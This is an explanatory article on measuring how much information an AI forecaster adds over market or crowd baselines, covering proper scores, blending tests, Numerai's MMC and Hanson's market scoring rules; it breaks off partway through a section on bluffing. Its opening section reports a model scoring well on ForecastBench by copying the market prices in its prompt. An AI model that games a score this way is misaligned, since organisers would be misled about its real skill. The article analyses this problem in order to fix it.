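# Crediting an AI forecaster for the information it adds

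## Why an accurate forecast may add nothing

A probability forecast states how likely a future event is, such as a 70% chance that a central bank will cut its interest rate in March. Some people make these forecasts in tournaments, for prizes or for fun. Prediction markets produce them because the price of a contract that pays $1 if an event happens can serve as a rough probability. AI systems now make them too. A typical AI forecaster is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that searches the news, reasons about what it finds and returns a probability.

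Organisers judge all these forecasters by waiting to see whether the event happens, then comparing the outcome with the stated probability. This tests accuracy well but usefulness less well, because market prices and crowd forecasts (many people's probabilities combined into one, often by taking the median) are public and usually quite good. A system that repeats the market price will score about as well as the market, but people who could already read the price learn nothing from it. If the score determines who wins prize money or serves as the reward in training a model, it rewards looking up existing forecasts.

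One leading model has scored well by copying the market's forecasts. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks language models about future events and takes half of its questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. On one of its leaderboards, the models receive the market's forecast along with the question. In October 2025 the best model on market questions was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, although it was eight months old and had newer rivals. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) traced its lead to copying. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts in its prompt. It returned the market's exact figure on 26 of 122 questions, and the median gap was half a percentage point. The price in the prompt was typically ten days old by the deadline, so a model that fetched the current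 price would have done better.

Such a leaderboard leaves out added information, which is the improvement in score that a forecast brings to a stated baseline or to a combined forecast. A baseline is the forecast used for comparison, such as a flat 50%, the crowd's median or a market price.

### Scoring a probability

This field mainly uses two scores. One is the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, multiplied here by 100 to make the numbers easier to read. If a forecaster says 70% and the event happens, the score is 100 × ln 0.7 = −35.7. If the event does not happen, the score is 100 × ln 0.3 = −120.4, because the forecaster gave that outcome a 30% probability. The highest possible score is zero, and scores closer to zero are better.

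The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

The two differ most at the extremes. A Brier score can never be worse than 1, while the log score has no lower limit. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the scoring guide of a large forecasting platform, gives the example of raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9%. On the scale used above, this gains 0.9 points if the forecast is right and loses 230 if it is wrong. A forecast of 100% for something that fails to happen scores minus infinity, so Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes/no questions. Anyone who uses a log score as a reward needs a similar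 limit, or a single overconfident answer can outweigh a thousand good ones.

Both scores are proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A rule would not be proper if the score were simply the probability placed on what happened. Under that rule, a 70% forecast of an event that occurs would score 0.7. Metaculus gives the example of a fair die. Someone who knows that the chance of a six is about 17% would score 0.72 on average by reporting 17% and 0.80 by reporting 5%, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

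The table gives the score that a forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely should expect from each of three reports. For example, an honest report of 70% has an expected log score of 0.7 × (−35.7) + 0.3 × (−120.4) = −61.1.

| Report | Probability placed on the outcome (higher is better) | Log score × 100 (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −69.3 | 0.25 |
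| 70% (honest) | 0.58 | −61.1 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.66 | −76.5 | 0.25 |

Under the log and Brier scores honesty wins. Under the naive rule the forecaster should shade towards certainty, all the way to 100%.

A proper score rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe, however they came to believe it. Someone who reads a market price of 70%, finds it convincing and reports 70% is being honest, and gets the same score as someone who spent a week reaching 70% from scratch. Copying therefore breaks no rule, and every other proper score would also give the two forecasters the same result. To credit only the information a forecaster adds, we have to change what the score is compared with.

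Comparing a forecaster with a baseline at least preserves the incentive to report honestly. The forecaster cannot influence the baseline's score, so subtracting it from the forecaster's own score does not change which report scores highest.

### Two clues, three forecasters

*Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* (Conitzer, 2009) gives an abstract example of how individual scores go wrong even when everyone is honest and nobody copies. Applying it to a drug approval makes it easier to picture.

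Three forecasters estimate the probability that a regulator will approve a certain drug this year. The prior, which is the probability before anyone looks into the question, is 50%. Forecasters 1 and 2 have both read the same encouraging trial report (clue A). Forecaster 3 has not seen the report but knows that the regulator has scheduled an inspection of the factory (clue B). Either clue alone justifies a forecast of 70%, and both together justify 90%. The regulator approves the drug.

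Each forecaster's score against the prior is the log score of their forecast minus the log score of 50%. This difference depends on the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a 70% forecast earns 100 × ln(0.7/0.5) = 33.6 points.

| | Probability | Points over the 50% prior |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 (clue A) | 70% | 33.6 |
| Forecaster 2 (clue A) | 70% | 33.6 |
| Forecaster 3 (clue B) | 70% | 33.6 |
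| Sum of the three, before rounding | | 100.9 |
| Both clues together | 90% | 58.8 |

The organiser awards 100.9 points, but the group's combined information is worth only 100 × ln 1.8 = 58.8. Most of the excess is the 33.6 points forecaster 2 receives for clue A, which had already been rewarded. Conitzer calls this "paying twice for the same information". If a hundred forecasters had read the trial report instead of two, the organiser would award about 3,365 points for a clue worth 33.6.

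The other 8.5 points of the excess would remain even without forecaster 2. Moving a forecast from 50% to 70% is worth 33.6 points, but moving it from 70% to 90% is worth only 25.1, because equal increases in probability earn fewer points as the forecast nears certainty. Forecasters 1 and 3 each receive 33.6 points, though only one of them can have moved the group from 50% to 70%.

This doesn't depend on the drug being approved. Given both clues, the true chance of approval is 90%, so we can average the scores over approvals and refusals in that proportion. Each forecaster's expected score is then 25.2 points, or about 75.5 for all three, while the pooled forecast's is 36.8. The organiser still awards roughly twice as many points as the pooled forecast would earn.

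The 90% is in a sense arbitrary. If the clues were independent pieces of evidence, each would multiply the odds of approval by 7/3, and together they would raise even odds to 49 to 9, or about 84%. Here the clues reinforce each other slightly more, as they would if drugs headed for refusal sometimes showed one of the two signs but showed both less often than coincidence would predict. Conitzer proves that any assignment of probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 to the possible subgroups can be their pooled forecasts in some consistent set-up. A designer therefore cannot work out the group's joint forecast from the individual forecasts.

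The three individual forecasts are all 70%, so an organiser who sees only the numbers can't tell that forecaster 3 knows something different. A crowd forecast made from those numbers, such as their median, stays at 70% and is worth 33.6 points. It gains the other 25.1 points only if it combines the two clues, either because the forecasters share their reasons or because a combining rule has learned from past questions which forecasters' errors tend to differ.

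Scoring each forecaster separately also encourages them to gather what others already know. With only clue A, forecaster 1 does best by reporting honestly what that clue implies. If forecaster 1 also learned clue B, the best move would be to report 90% and collect 58.8 points, even though forecaster 3 had already supplied that clue. Gathering what others know is a sensible way to become accurate, but individual scores give it the same credit as new information.

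### Added to what?

Forecaster 2 added 33.6 points compared with the 50% prior, but nothing compared with what forecaster 1 already supplied. If the two published one after the other, the first to publish moved the public forecast from 50% to 70% and the second did not move it, so forecaster 2's contribution depends on who was quicker. These are three correct answers to different questions, and a prize for "added information" is undefined until the organiser specifies which one is meant.

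Each comparison has its own methods. An organiser with a good public baseline, such as a liquid market, can check whether a forecast improves on it. When several forecasters feed one combined forecast, credit can depend on how much worse the combination would be without each of them, or on each forecaster's average contribution over every order in which the group could have formed (the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory). When forecasts arrive over time, payment can depend on how much each one changes a shared probability, or on how long a good forecast stood.

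The choice of definition matters less when a forecaster is far worse than the public baseline, because it then deserves little credit under any definition. Most AI systems used to be that far behind, but that is no longer the case.

### AI forecasters at the end of 2026

In Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments, AI bots answer the same questions as a team of ten Metaculus professional forecasters. On a yes/no question that resolves yes, the head-to-head score is 100 times the logarithm of the bots' probability divided by the professionals'. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots' team of ten scored −20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer.

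A gap of 0.26 points is the difference between a forecast of 70% and one of about 70.2%. The p-value is 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would show a gap at least this large more than nine times in ten. A real edge of a few points either way could still go unnoticed, since in the spring, on 99 shared questions, the 95% confidence interval ran from 4.87 points in the professionals' favour to 2.37 in the bots'. Even so, four of the ten professionals individually outscored every single bot in the summer.

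The same results show that adding forecasters can make a team worse. Metaculus combines a team's yes/no forecasts by taking the median, and a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08 against the professionals. Adding 264 bots to the best ten lowered the team's score by almost 12 points a question. Many of those bots presumably had true and relevant information, but their extra votes made the median worse.

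ForecastBench shows a similar convergence. In October 2025 its best model had a Brier score of 0.101, still behind the 0.081 of the superforecasters, people with outstanding records in past tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The institute added that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical extrapolation, and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

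Other observers go a little further. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August 2026 AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, which was still under way. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best humans. De Neufville works with one of the AI forecasting companies and called such results closer to exhibition matches than to strict contests. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) treats the matter as settled for ordinary questions and puts general-purpose models only about six months behind the specialised systems.

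The sharpest reply to the parity claim came from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work. Its *Not So Fast* (2026) objected that the human baseline was two years old, which new human forecasts would fix. It also objected that nobody had checked whether the top systems were forecasting at all or merely repackaging market prices. That question is valid despite the company's obvious interest in the answer, and new human forecasts would not settle it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, then checked the benchmark's record against the prices in the prompts and found that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the price.

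A forecaster that is less accurate than the market can still be useful. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur and colleagues (2025) tested a system that searches news sources and reconciles several forecasts of the same event. On questions from heavily traded prediction markets, the system was less accurate than the market, but its forecasts combined with the market's were more accurate than the market alone. A leaderboard of individual scores would rank the system below a program that copies the market price.

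## Testing whether a forecast improves on the crowd or the market

Because a less accurate forecast can still improve the market's, comparing the two scores is only part of measuring added information. The simplest full procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the baseline before any question resolves.
2. Record the baseline at the moment the forecaster answers.
3. When the questions resolve, score both forecasts and average the difference.
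4. Check whether some blend of the two would have scored better than the baseline alone.

Steps 1 to 3 show whether the forecaster could replace the baseline, while step 4 shows whether it could improve the baseline, which is closer to what most organisers want to pay for.

### Scoring the difference at the right moment

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) sets out the first three steps for AI agents that forecast questions from Polymarket, a large prediction market. Each agent submits sealed probabilities before a deadline, and the contest records the market price at the deadline. The agent's Alpha Score is the price's Brier score minus the agent's. If the price is 60%, the agent says 80% and the event happens, the price scores 0.16, the agent scores 0.04 and the Alpha Score is 0.12. An agent that repeats the price gets an Alpha Score of zero on every question.

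If the true chance of the event is *q*, the market price is *b* and the agent's forecast is *p*, the expected Alpha Score is (*b* − *q*)² − (*p* − *q*)². This is positive only when the forecast is closer to the true chance than the price is. The paper's leaderboard comes from simulated agents, so it is not evidence about real models, but the score is easy to adopt.

Giving the forecast and the market price the same deadline matters because prices can move a long way in a day. On 27 June 2025 Elon Musk announced that the AI model Grok 4 would come out just after 4 July, and the market's odds of a release that year jumped to between 95% and 99%. Comparing a forecast from 28 June with the price from 26 June would credit the forecaster for having read the news. The reverse mismatch would penalize a forecaster for not knowing about an announcement that hadn't been made yet.

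Models without search should be compared with an even older market price, because their knowledge stops when their training data ends. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares such models with Manifold, another forecasting market, using the price on each model's training cutoff date instead of the final price. The models' Brier scores were still 1.61 to 2.64 times the market's.

### Choosing what to compare with

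The easiest baseline to beat is a constant 50% forecast. When most questions resolve the same way, a forecaster can beat it without knowing anything about the individual questions. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 past Polymarket questions and no search tools. On questions that resolved after the cutoff, one of the models, Qwen 32B, had a Brier score of 0.210, better than the 0.25 for a constant 50% forecast. But a constant forecast equal to the overall share of yes answers scored 0.216, and Qwen's advantage over it was small enough to be due to chance. Four Claude models did beat that forecast, by 0.024 to 0.033.

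That constant is slightly unfair to the models, since nobody could have known the exact share of yes answers in advance. A bigger problem, which Li and colleagues list as a limitation, is that they did not compare the models with the market price. The price may already have reflected all the information that gave the Claude models their advantage.

Metaculus has used three baselines of increasing difficulty. On a yes/no question, let *p* be the probability a forecaster gave to what happened.

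- The **Baseline score** is 100 × log₂(*p*/0.5). Saying 50% earns 0, and certainty in the right answer would earn 100. A forecast of 80% earns 68 if it is right and loses 132 if it is wrong.
- The **Peer score** is 100 × (ln *p* − the average of the other forecasters' ln *p*). The Peer scores on any question add up to zero.
- The **Relative score**, which Metaculus began to phase out in late 2023, is the logarithm of *p*/*m*, where *m* is the median of everyone else's probabilities.

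Metaculus also averages these scores over the time a question is open. The drug example shows how the baseline affects the score at a single moment. Suppose forecaster 1, who has read the trial report (clue A), also hears about the factory inspection (clue B) and moves to 90%. Forecasters 2 and 3 stay at 70%, and the regulator approves the drug. The table uses the same scale for every comparison, 100 times the natural logarithm.

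| Baseline | Forecaster 1 (90%) | Forecasters 2 and 3 (70% each) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat 50% | 58.8 | 33.6 |
| Average log score of the other two (Peer) | 25.1 | −12.6 |
| Median of the other two (Relative) | 25.1 | −13.4 |
| Market price of 90%, with both clues priced in | 0 | −25.1 |

Forecaster 3 was the original source of clue B but has the same negative Peer score as forecaster 2, who added no new information. If forecaster 1 had stayed at 70%, all three Peer scores would have been zero.

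Another weakness of the Peer score here is that copying the crowd earns points. Suppose three people say 50%, 70% and 90%, and a fourth copies the median, 70%. The copier's Peer score is +2.8 if the event happens and +19.6 if it doesn't. Both scores are positive because the median avoids the heavy penalty that falls on the forecast furthest from the outcome. Metaculus' own crowd forecast has a positive average Peer score for the same reason.

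The Relative score is stricter, since copying the median earns zero. Metaculus said it moved away from this score because the crowd's median is very hard to beat, so most forecasters had negative scores. Many found this demoralising, and it discouraged people from entering tournaments. The score also depended on how Metaculus computed the crowd forecast, so any improvement to that method would have lowered everyone's results.

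Discouragement is a serious problem for a site that relies on volunteers, but it matters much less for a benchmark of AI systems. The Relative score's harshness is useful in a benchmark, because a negative average means that a reader would have done better with the public median. The second reason does apply to benchmarks, because an organiser who improves the crowd forecast halfway through a contest can no longer compare scores from before and after the change.

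A market price is usually the strictest baseline of all, provided enough people trade on it.

### Blending the forecast with the baseline

A blend moves the market price part of the way towards the forecast. With price *m*, forecast *f* and weight *w*, the blend is *m* + *w*(*f* − *m*), so the price has weight 1 − *w*. The test uses the value of *w* between 0 and 1 that gives the best average Brier score across all questions. This amounts to regressing outcomes on the price and the forecast, with weights that sum to one.

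The best weight has a simple formula. Call the two average Brier scores *B*ₘ for the market and *B*f for the forecaster, and let *D* be the average squared gap between the forecast and the price. Then

*w* = ½ + (*B*ₘ − *B*f) / (2*D*),

with anything below zero counted as zero and anything above one counted as one. Two equally accurate forecasts that differ at all get half the weight each. As the forecaster falls behind, its weight shrinks, but it reaches zero only when the shortfall in Brier score is as large as *D*.

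The threshold is *D* because the forecaster's expected shortfall would equal *D* if the market price were exactly right on every question. Each departure from the price would then worsen the forecaster's expected score by the square of the departure. A smaller shortfall means that some of the departures went in the right direction, so a less accurate forecast can still receive weight.

In the drug example, suppose there are many drugs, each with a good or bad trial report and good or bad factory news, and the four combinations are equally common. The chance of approval is 90% if both are good, 50% if only one is, and 10% if neither is. Traders have read only the trial reports, so the price is 70% after a good report and 30% after a bad one. Forecaster 3 has only the factory news, and says 70% when it is good and 30% when it is bad.

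Forecaster 3 and the market price both have an average Brier score of 0.21. But they disagree by 40 points on half the drugs, so *D*, the mean squared difference between them, is 0.08. The best blend weights them equally and scores 0.19. Forecaster 2 has read the same reports as the traders and always matches the price, so blending the two just gives the price again, and forecaster 2 adds nothing. Forecasters 2 and 3 have the same Brier score, so scoring each one separately would not show that only forecaster 3 adds information.

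The blend still misses half of the available gain. When both signs are good, the price and forecaster 3 are both at 70%, so every mixture of them is too, although the true chance is 90%. Someone who used both signs properly would score 0.17. A regression with free weights reaches that score because it can learn to add the two probabilities and subtract a half (0.7 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.9).

### The economists' version

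Economists have asked since the early 1970s whether one forecast "encompasses" another, meaning that it contains everything useful in the other. *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts* (Clements and Harvey, 2006) adapts tests of this to probabilities and compares three regressions of the outcome *y* on two forecasts.

| Regression | What it fixes in advance |
|---|---|
| *y* = *a* + *b*₁*f*₁ + *b*₂*f*₂ | Nothing |
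| *y* = *a* + (1 − *b*₂)*f*₁ + *b*₂*f*₂ | The weights sum to one |
| *y* = *a* + *f*₁ + *b*₂*f*₂ | The first forecast has a weight of one |

In each case the null hypothesis is that *b*₂ is zero, meaning the second forecast adds nothing. The alternative is usually that *b*₂ is positive. The blending test is the middle regression without the constant *a*.

The three agreed when both forecasts came from fitted models that made the best use of their own data. They could disagree when the forecasts used their information badly, as many people and language models do. Suppose the price is 90% or 10%, equally often, when the true chances are 70% and 30%. A forecaster who always says 50% gets half the weight in a blend, because averaging with 50% corrects the price's overconfidence. The regression with free weights would shrink the price towards 50% by itself, so the constant forecast would add nothing.

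So a positive weight can mean that the forecaster has information about particular questions, or only that it corrects a habitual error in the baseline. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov separate these by splitting the Alpha Score into gains in calibration and gains in resolution. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and it has good resolution if it gives different probabilities to questions that turn out differently. A formula can correct calibration without new information, so an organiser who wants to pay for information should first use past questions to correct the baseline's calibration.

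The direction of the test also matters, because crediting a new forecaster requires testing whether its forecast adds anything to the benchmark. *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026) runs an encompassing regression in the other direction. It tests whether a standard benchmark adds anything to a new model, and finds that it does not.

### The test on Bridgewater's system

*AIA Forecaster*, from a research group at the investment firm Bridgewater, contains the fullest blending test of an AI forecaster so far. Its system uses ten agents that search the news and forecast independently. A supervising agent then runs more searches to settle their disagreements, and a formula pushes the result away from 50%, because language models' forecasts tend to be too close to it.

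The researchers built a hard set of 1,610 questions by asking about each of 322 prediction markets on five dates. The markets covered politics, economics and technology and resolved between 2 April and 23 May 2025. The researchers kept only markets that had been open for at least a week and had traded at least 5,000 contracts. They also used 76 market questions from ForecastBench. To score the blend on each question, they computed the weights from all the other questions.

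| Questions | System alone | Market price alone | Weight on the system (95% interval) | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily traded markets (1,610) | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) | 0.106 |
| ForecastBench market questions (76) | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.079 |

On the heavily traded markets, the system scored worse than the price (p = 0.057) but still received about a third of the weight. The formula for the best weight shows how this could happen. A weight of 0.33 and a shortfall of 0.015 imply that *D* was about 0.045, so the system typically differed from the price by around 21 percentage points. If those differences had been pure noise, the shortfall would have been three times as large.

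Five forecasts on the same market share a single outcome, so if the researchers resampled all 1,610 questions as though they were independent, the interval around the weight is too narrow.

On the ForecastBench questions, blending in the price made the score slightly worse, 0.079 against 0.075. But a second experiment weakens that result. The researchers ran their forecaster on the same questions with and without search, and with and without the price in its prompt.

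| | No price in the prompt | Price in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The price alone scored 0.096. The system scored 0.075 when it was given the price, so it is not surprising that adding the price again didn't help. When it searched without the price, it scored 0.085, and giving it the price improved that by 0.010. The 0.085 is better evidence of skill, because the system beat the price without having access to it.

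Without search, the model that saw the price scored 0.103, worse than the price itself. Alur and colleagues found the same problem in 2024 results. The language model that did best on the full ForecastBench question set scored 0.109 on these market questions with the price in its prompt, worse than if it had repeated the price.

The group also ran the system on live markets, where no outcome could leak. On the 64 that closed in time, it scored 0.100 against the market's 0.111 without having seen the prices, but 64 questions are too few to tell which forecasts better. For 1,750 markets that were still open, the researchers scored each forecast by its closeness to the market price. This is a quick way to check whether search helps, but it can't measure added information, because a program that copied the price would get the best possible score.

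### Repeating the test in 2026

Later results are mixed. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studies markets on whether someone will say a particular word or phrase. It finds that combining the market's probability with a language model's forecast improved prediction.

Tao, Li and Fan (2026) got the opposite result in *ForecastGym*. Every two days they saved what four commercial search services returned for open questions on Polymarket and Kalshi, another prediction market. After the outcomes were known, they removed anything that showed the question's own market price and gave the saved pages to four models. On 144 questions, the market's last price before the cutoff scored 0.176, and the models did worse, scoring between 0.217 and 0.244. Even a blend weighted towards the market did worse than the price alone.

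The models were about as well calibrated as the market, but their resolution was only half as good. Tao and colleagues had a model that was given the outcomes examine the worst misses. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap in resolution to public information the models had missed as to information they had misread. For one album, every search service returned first-week sales projections of at most 46,000. Traders gave a 99% chance to more than 50,000, and the album sold 61,000. On match results and other standard sports questions, the models came within 0.004 of the market.

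Either the search method or the choice of questions could explain why this result differs from Bridgewater's. Tao's team used mostly smaller, cheaper models and a fixed set of search results, and more than half of their forecasts were on sports. Bridgewater's agents chose their own searches, and the system combined ten runs on questions about politics, economics and technology.

A model can also still forecast worse than the market when its prompt includes the market's prices. When Tao and colleagues showed Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash the market's quotes, the gap between its forecasts and the quotes shrank by about half. Its Brier score improved by 0.018 but was still 0.010 worse than the market price's score.

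### Numerai pays for what its combined model lacks

Numerai, a hedge fund, pays outside data scientists based on a version of this test. They submit predictions and stake money on them. Numerai averages the submissions, giving more weight to larger stakes, and trades on the result, which it calls the Meta Model.

Numerai's *Meta Model Contribution (MMC)* documentation defines the score in four steps. Numerai ranks a participant's predictions and rescales them to a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It does the same to the Meta Model. It then subtracts from the predictions whatever part moves in line with the Meta Model, and measures how far the remainder varies together with the actual results. As a formula,

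MMC = average of (*p* − *r m*) × *t*,

where *p* is a rescaled prediction, *m* is the Meta Model's, *r* is the correlation between the two and *t* is the result minus its average. Someone who submits a copy of the Meta Model has no remainder and scores zero. The score is positive exactly when an economist's regression with free weights would give the submission a positive weight next to the Meta Model.

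Unlike a proper score, Numerai's Meta Model Contribution (MMC) gives the highest score to a submission that is not the participant's best prediction. If a submission has a correlation of 0.9 with the Meta Model, removing the part they share leaves a remainder with a standard deviation of about 0.44, and no later step scales it back up. A participant who could guess the Meta Model would do better to submit only the remainder, because Numerai would rescale it to a standard deviation of 1 and the score would be about 2.3 times higher.

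The Meta Model also includes the participant's own submission, weighted by stake, so a large staker's submission is measured partly against itself. This now affects payouts in the cryptocurrency tournament too, because Numerai measures contribution there against the stake-weighted model for rounds starting on or after 18 February 2025. Earlier rounds used an average in which stake size made no difference above a small minimum.

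Numerai has a companion score that replaces the Meta Model with the company's own benchmark models. For live predictions, it uses the benchmarks that existed at the time. For tests on past data, it uses the benchmark trained on the current payout target, because a new model built with better data would look misleadingly good beside an old benchmark.

### Weak baselines and small gaps

All of these tests depend on the quality of the baseline, and a market price is not always a good baseline. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, reversed the blending test by asking whether prices from 16 Polymarket markets on weekly US flu hospitalisations added anything to FluSight, a forecast that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention builds by combining many research groups' models. The best blend gave the market no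 weight under the Brier and log scores. Under a third score it gave the market 18% of the weight, but the gain was negligible.

These markets were thinly traded, with $15,000 to $25,000 changing hands in a typical week, compared with about $3.7 billion for the 2024 presidential election. In the first market studied, traders put a 7.8% probability on the cumulative total being lower than the one already reported, which was impossible. An AI forecaster could beat such a price by reading the official count. An organiser who paid for that improvement would be paying for public information, so on thinly traded questions the baseline should be the best public forecast from any source.

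Small improvements are also hard to distinguish from luck. By Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's formula, an agent that typically differs from the market price by 15 percentage points needs about 350 resolved questions to show a true edge of 0.02 in Brier score. It needs about 1,400 for an edge of 0.01 and more than 5,500 for an edge of 0.005. These figures assume independent questions, so several forecasts on the same market count as fewer independent questions.

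## Paying for each change to a shared forecast: market scoring rules

When an organiser compares each forecaster with the market price separately, two forecasters who beat it with the same piece of news both get full credit. The economist Robin Hanson avoided this double payment by comparing each forecaster with whoever forecast just before. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, calls the scheme a market scoring rule. It has three steps:

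1. The organiser posts a starting probability.
2. Anyone may replace the posted probability with a new one, as often as they like.
3. When the question resolves, each forecaster receives, for every change they made, the score of the new probability minus the score of the old one.

The scheme works with any proper score. A forecaster who agrees with the posted probability and leaves it alone earns nothing, while one who makes it worse owes the organiser money. Hanson therefore has forecasters deposit enough beforehand to cover their largest possible loss.

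Each forecaster receives the score of their own forecast and pays the score of the previous one. The organiser therefore pays out and collects every score between the starting one and the final one, so these cancel. The organiser's total payment is the final score minus the starting score, however many people took part.

In the drug example, suppose the organiser starts the probability at 50% and forecasters 1, 2 and 3 arrive in that order. Forecaster 1 has read the trial report and moves the probability to 70%. Forecaster 2 has read the same report, so leaves it there. Forecaster 3 knows about the factory inspection, combines that with what forecaster 1's move revealed, and moves the probability to 90%.

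| | Change | Pay if the regulator approves | Pay if the regulator refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 50% to 70% | 33.6 | −51.1 |
| Forecaster 2 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Forecaster 3 | 70% to 90% | 25.1 | −109.9 |
| Sum, before rounding | 50% to 90% | 58.8 | −160.9 |

If the regulator approves the drug, the organiser pays a total of 58.8 points, which is the pooled forecast's score against 50%. The organiser would have paid 100.9 points if it had scored the three separately against 50%. The total would still be 58.8 if a hundred people had read the trial report.

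Forecaster 3 risks 109.9 points to gain 25.1. At a 90% chance of approval, the bet is worth taking because its expected gain is 0.9 × 25.1 − 0.1 × 109.9 = 11.6 points.

The example assumes that everyone knows who holds which kind of clue. Without that knowledge, forecaster 3 could not tell from the 70% figure whether the earlier move came from the trial report or from someone else who knew about the inspection.

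An ordinary betting market also rewards people for moving a price, but every bet needs somebody on the other side. Hanson considers a question where one person has information and everyone else knows they lack it. Nobody should accept that person's bets, so the information never reaches the price. Under a market scoring rule, the organiser accepts every bet according to a formula and provides a subsidy that makes it worth taking part. This matters for AI forecasters, which can cover thousands of obscure questions that attract few traders.

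### The logarithmic version and what it costs

The table uses the log score. A forecaster who moves the probability of what eventually happens from *p* to *p*′ receives *b* × ln(*p*′/*p*), where *b* scales the payment and is 100 in the example.

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, shows that this is equivalent to an automatic dealer selling shares. A Yes share pays 1 point if the event happens and a No share pays 1 point if it doesn't. When forecasters hold *q*ʏ Yes shares and *q*ɴ No shares between them, the cost function is

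*C* = *b* × ln(e^(*q*ʏ/*b*) + e^(*q*ɴ/*b*)).

A buyer pays the value of *C* after the purchase minus its value before. The price of a Yes share is also the posted probability:

price = e^(*q*ʏ/*b*) / (e^(*q*ʏ/*b*) + e^(*q*ɴ/*b*)).

At the start nobody holds any shares and the price is 50%. To raise it to 70%, forecaster 1 must buy 84.7 Yes shares. They cost 51.1 points, about 0.60 each, because the price climbs from 0.50 to 0.70 during the purchase. If the regulator approves, the shares pay 84.7 points, a profit of 33.6. If it refuses, forecaster 1 loses the 51.1 points. Both the profit and the loss match the table.

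With *b* = 10, the same move would take a tenth as many shares and earn a tenth as much. A small *b* makes the price easy to move and gives forecasters little reason to do research. A large *b* fixes both problems but costs the organiser more.

On a question with two outcomes and a starting forecast of 50%, the organiser can lose at most *b* × ln 2, which is 69.3 points when *b* = 100. The loss reaches this limit only if the final forecast puts 100% on the outcome that happened. If the starting forecast gives *n* outcomes equal probability, the limit is *b* × ln *n*. An organiser with $1,000 to spend on a yes/no question can set *b* to about 1,443.

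Hanson advises the organiser to start at their own best estimate, because that minimises the expected bill. If a trusted public price stands at 90%, starting there caps the expected bill at 32.5 points instead of 69.3, and nobody earns anything for copying that price into the contest. But it also raises the worst-case bill to 230.3 points, which the organiser owes if the event doesn't happen and somebody knew it wouldn't.

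The stakes are lower with the Brier score. If the organiser paid each forecaster the old Brier score minus the new one, forecaster 1 would receive 0.16 and forecaster 3 would receive 0.08 after an approval. After a refusal, they would pay 0.24 and 0.32 respectively. No single change can cost a forecaster more than 1, so the organiser does not need the limits on probabilities that the log score requires.

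### The pay depends on who arrives first

Suppose the three forecasters arrive in the opposite order and the regulator approves the drug. Forecaster 3 moves the probability from 50% to 70% and earns 33.6 points. Forecaster 2 uses the trial report to move the probability to 90% and earns 25.1. Forecaster 1 has no further change to make and earns no points.

The organiser still pays 58.8 points in total and the final forecast is still 90%, but every individual payment has changed. Forecaster 1 had the same information but went from 33.6 points to zero. Ranking forecasters by these payments would partly rank them by speed, and when news breaks, forecasters would race to report first. Averaging each forecaster's payment over every possible order would remove the effect of reporting order, but the organiser would need to know what the group would have forecast in each order.

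Making payment depend on the order of contributions makes sense when the organiser wants a good public forecast as early as possible, because only the first person to supply the trial report improved that forecast.

### Honest once, tempted twice

A forecaster who makes only one change should report honestly, because the old probability is a baseline they cannot influence. In *Gaming Prediction Markets*, Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010) prove that this also holds for anyone's last change, however many they made before. The result assumes that forecasters care only about their expected pay, not risk.

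Someone who plans to bet again can also bet against their own information to mislead later forecasters, then profit from those forecasters' mistakes. Chen and colleagues call this bluffing.

This can happen in the many-drug version of the drug example from the blending test, where two good signs mean a 90% chance of approval, one means 50% and none means 10%. With forecaster 2 left out for now, forecaster 1 has a good trial report and can change the shared forecast both before and after forecaster 3, who takes every change at face value.

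| Forecaster 1's plan | Forecaster 1's expected pay | Forecaster 3's expected pay |
|---|---|---|
| Move to 70% at once | 8.2 | 10.2 |
| Wait until forecaster 3 has moved | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| Move to 30%, then correct the price later | 18.3 | 0.1 |

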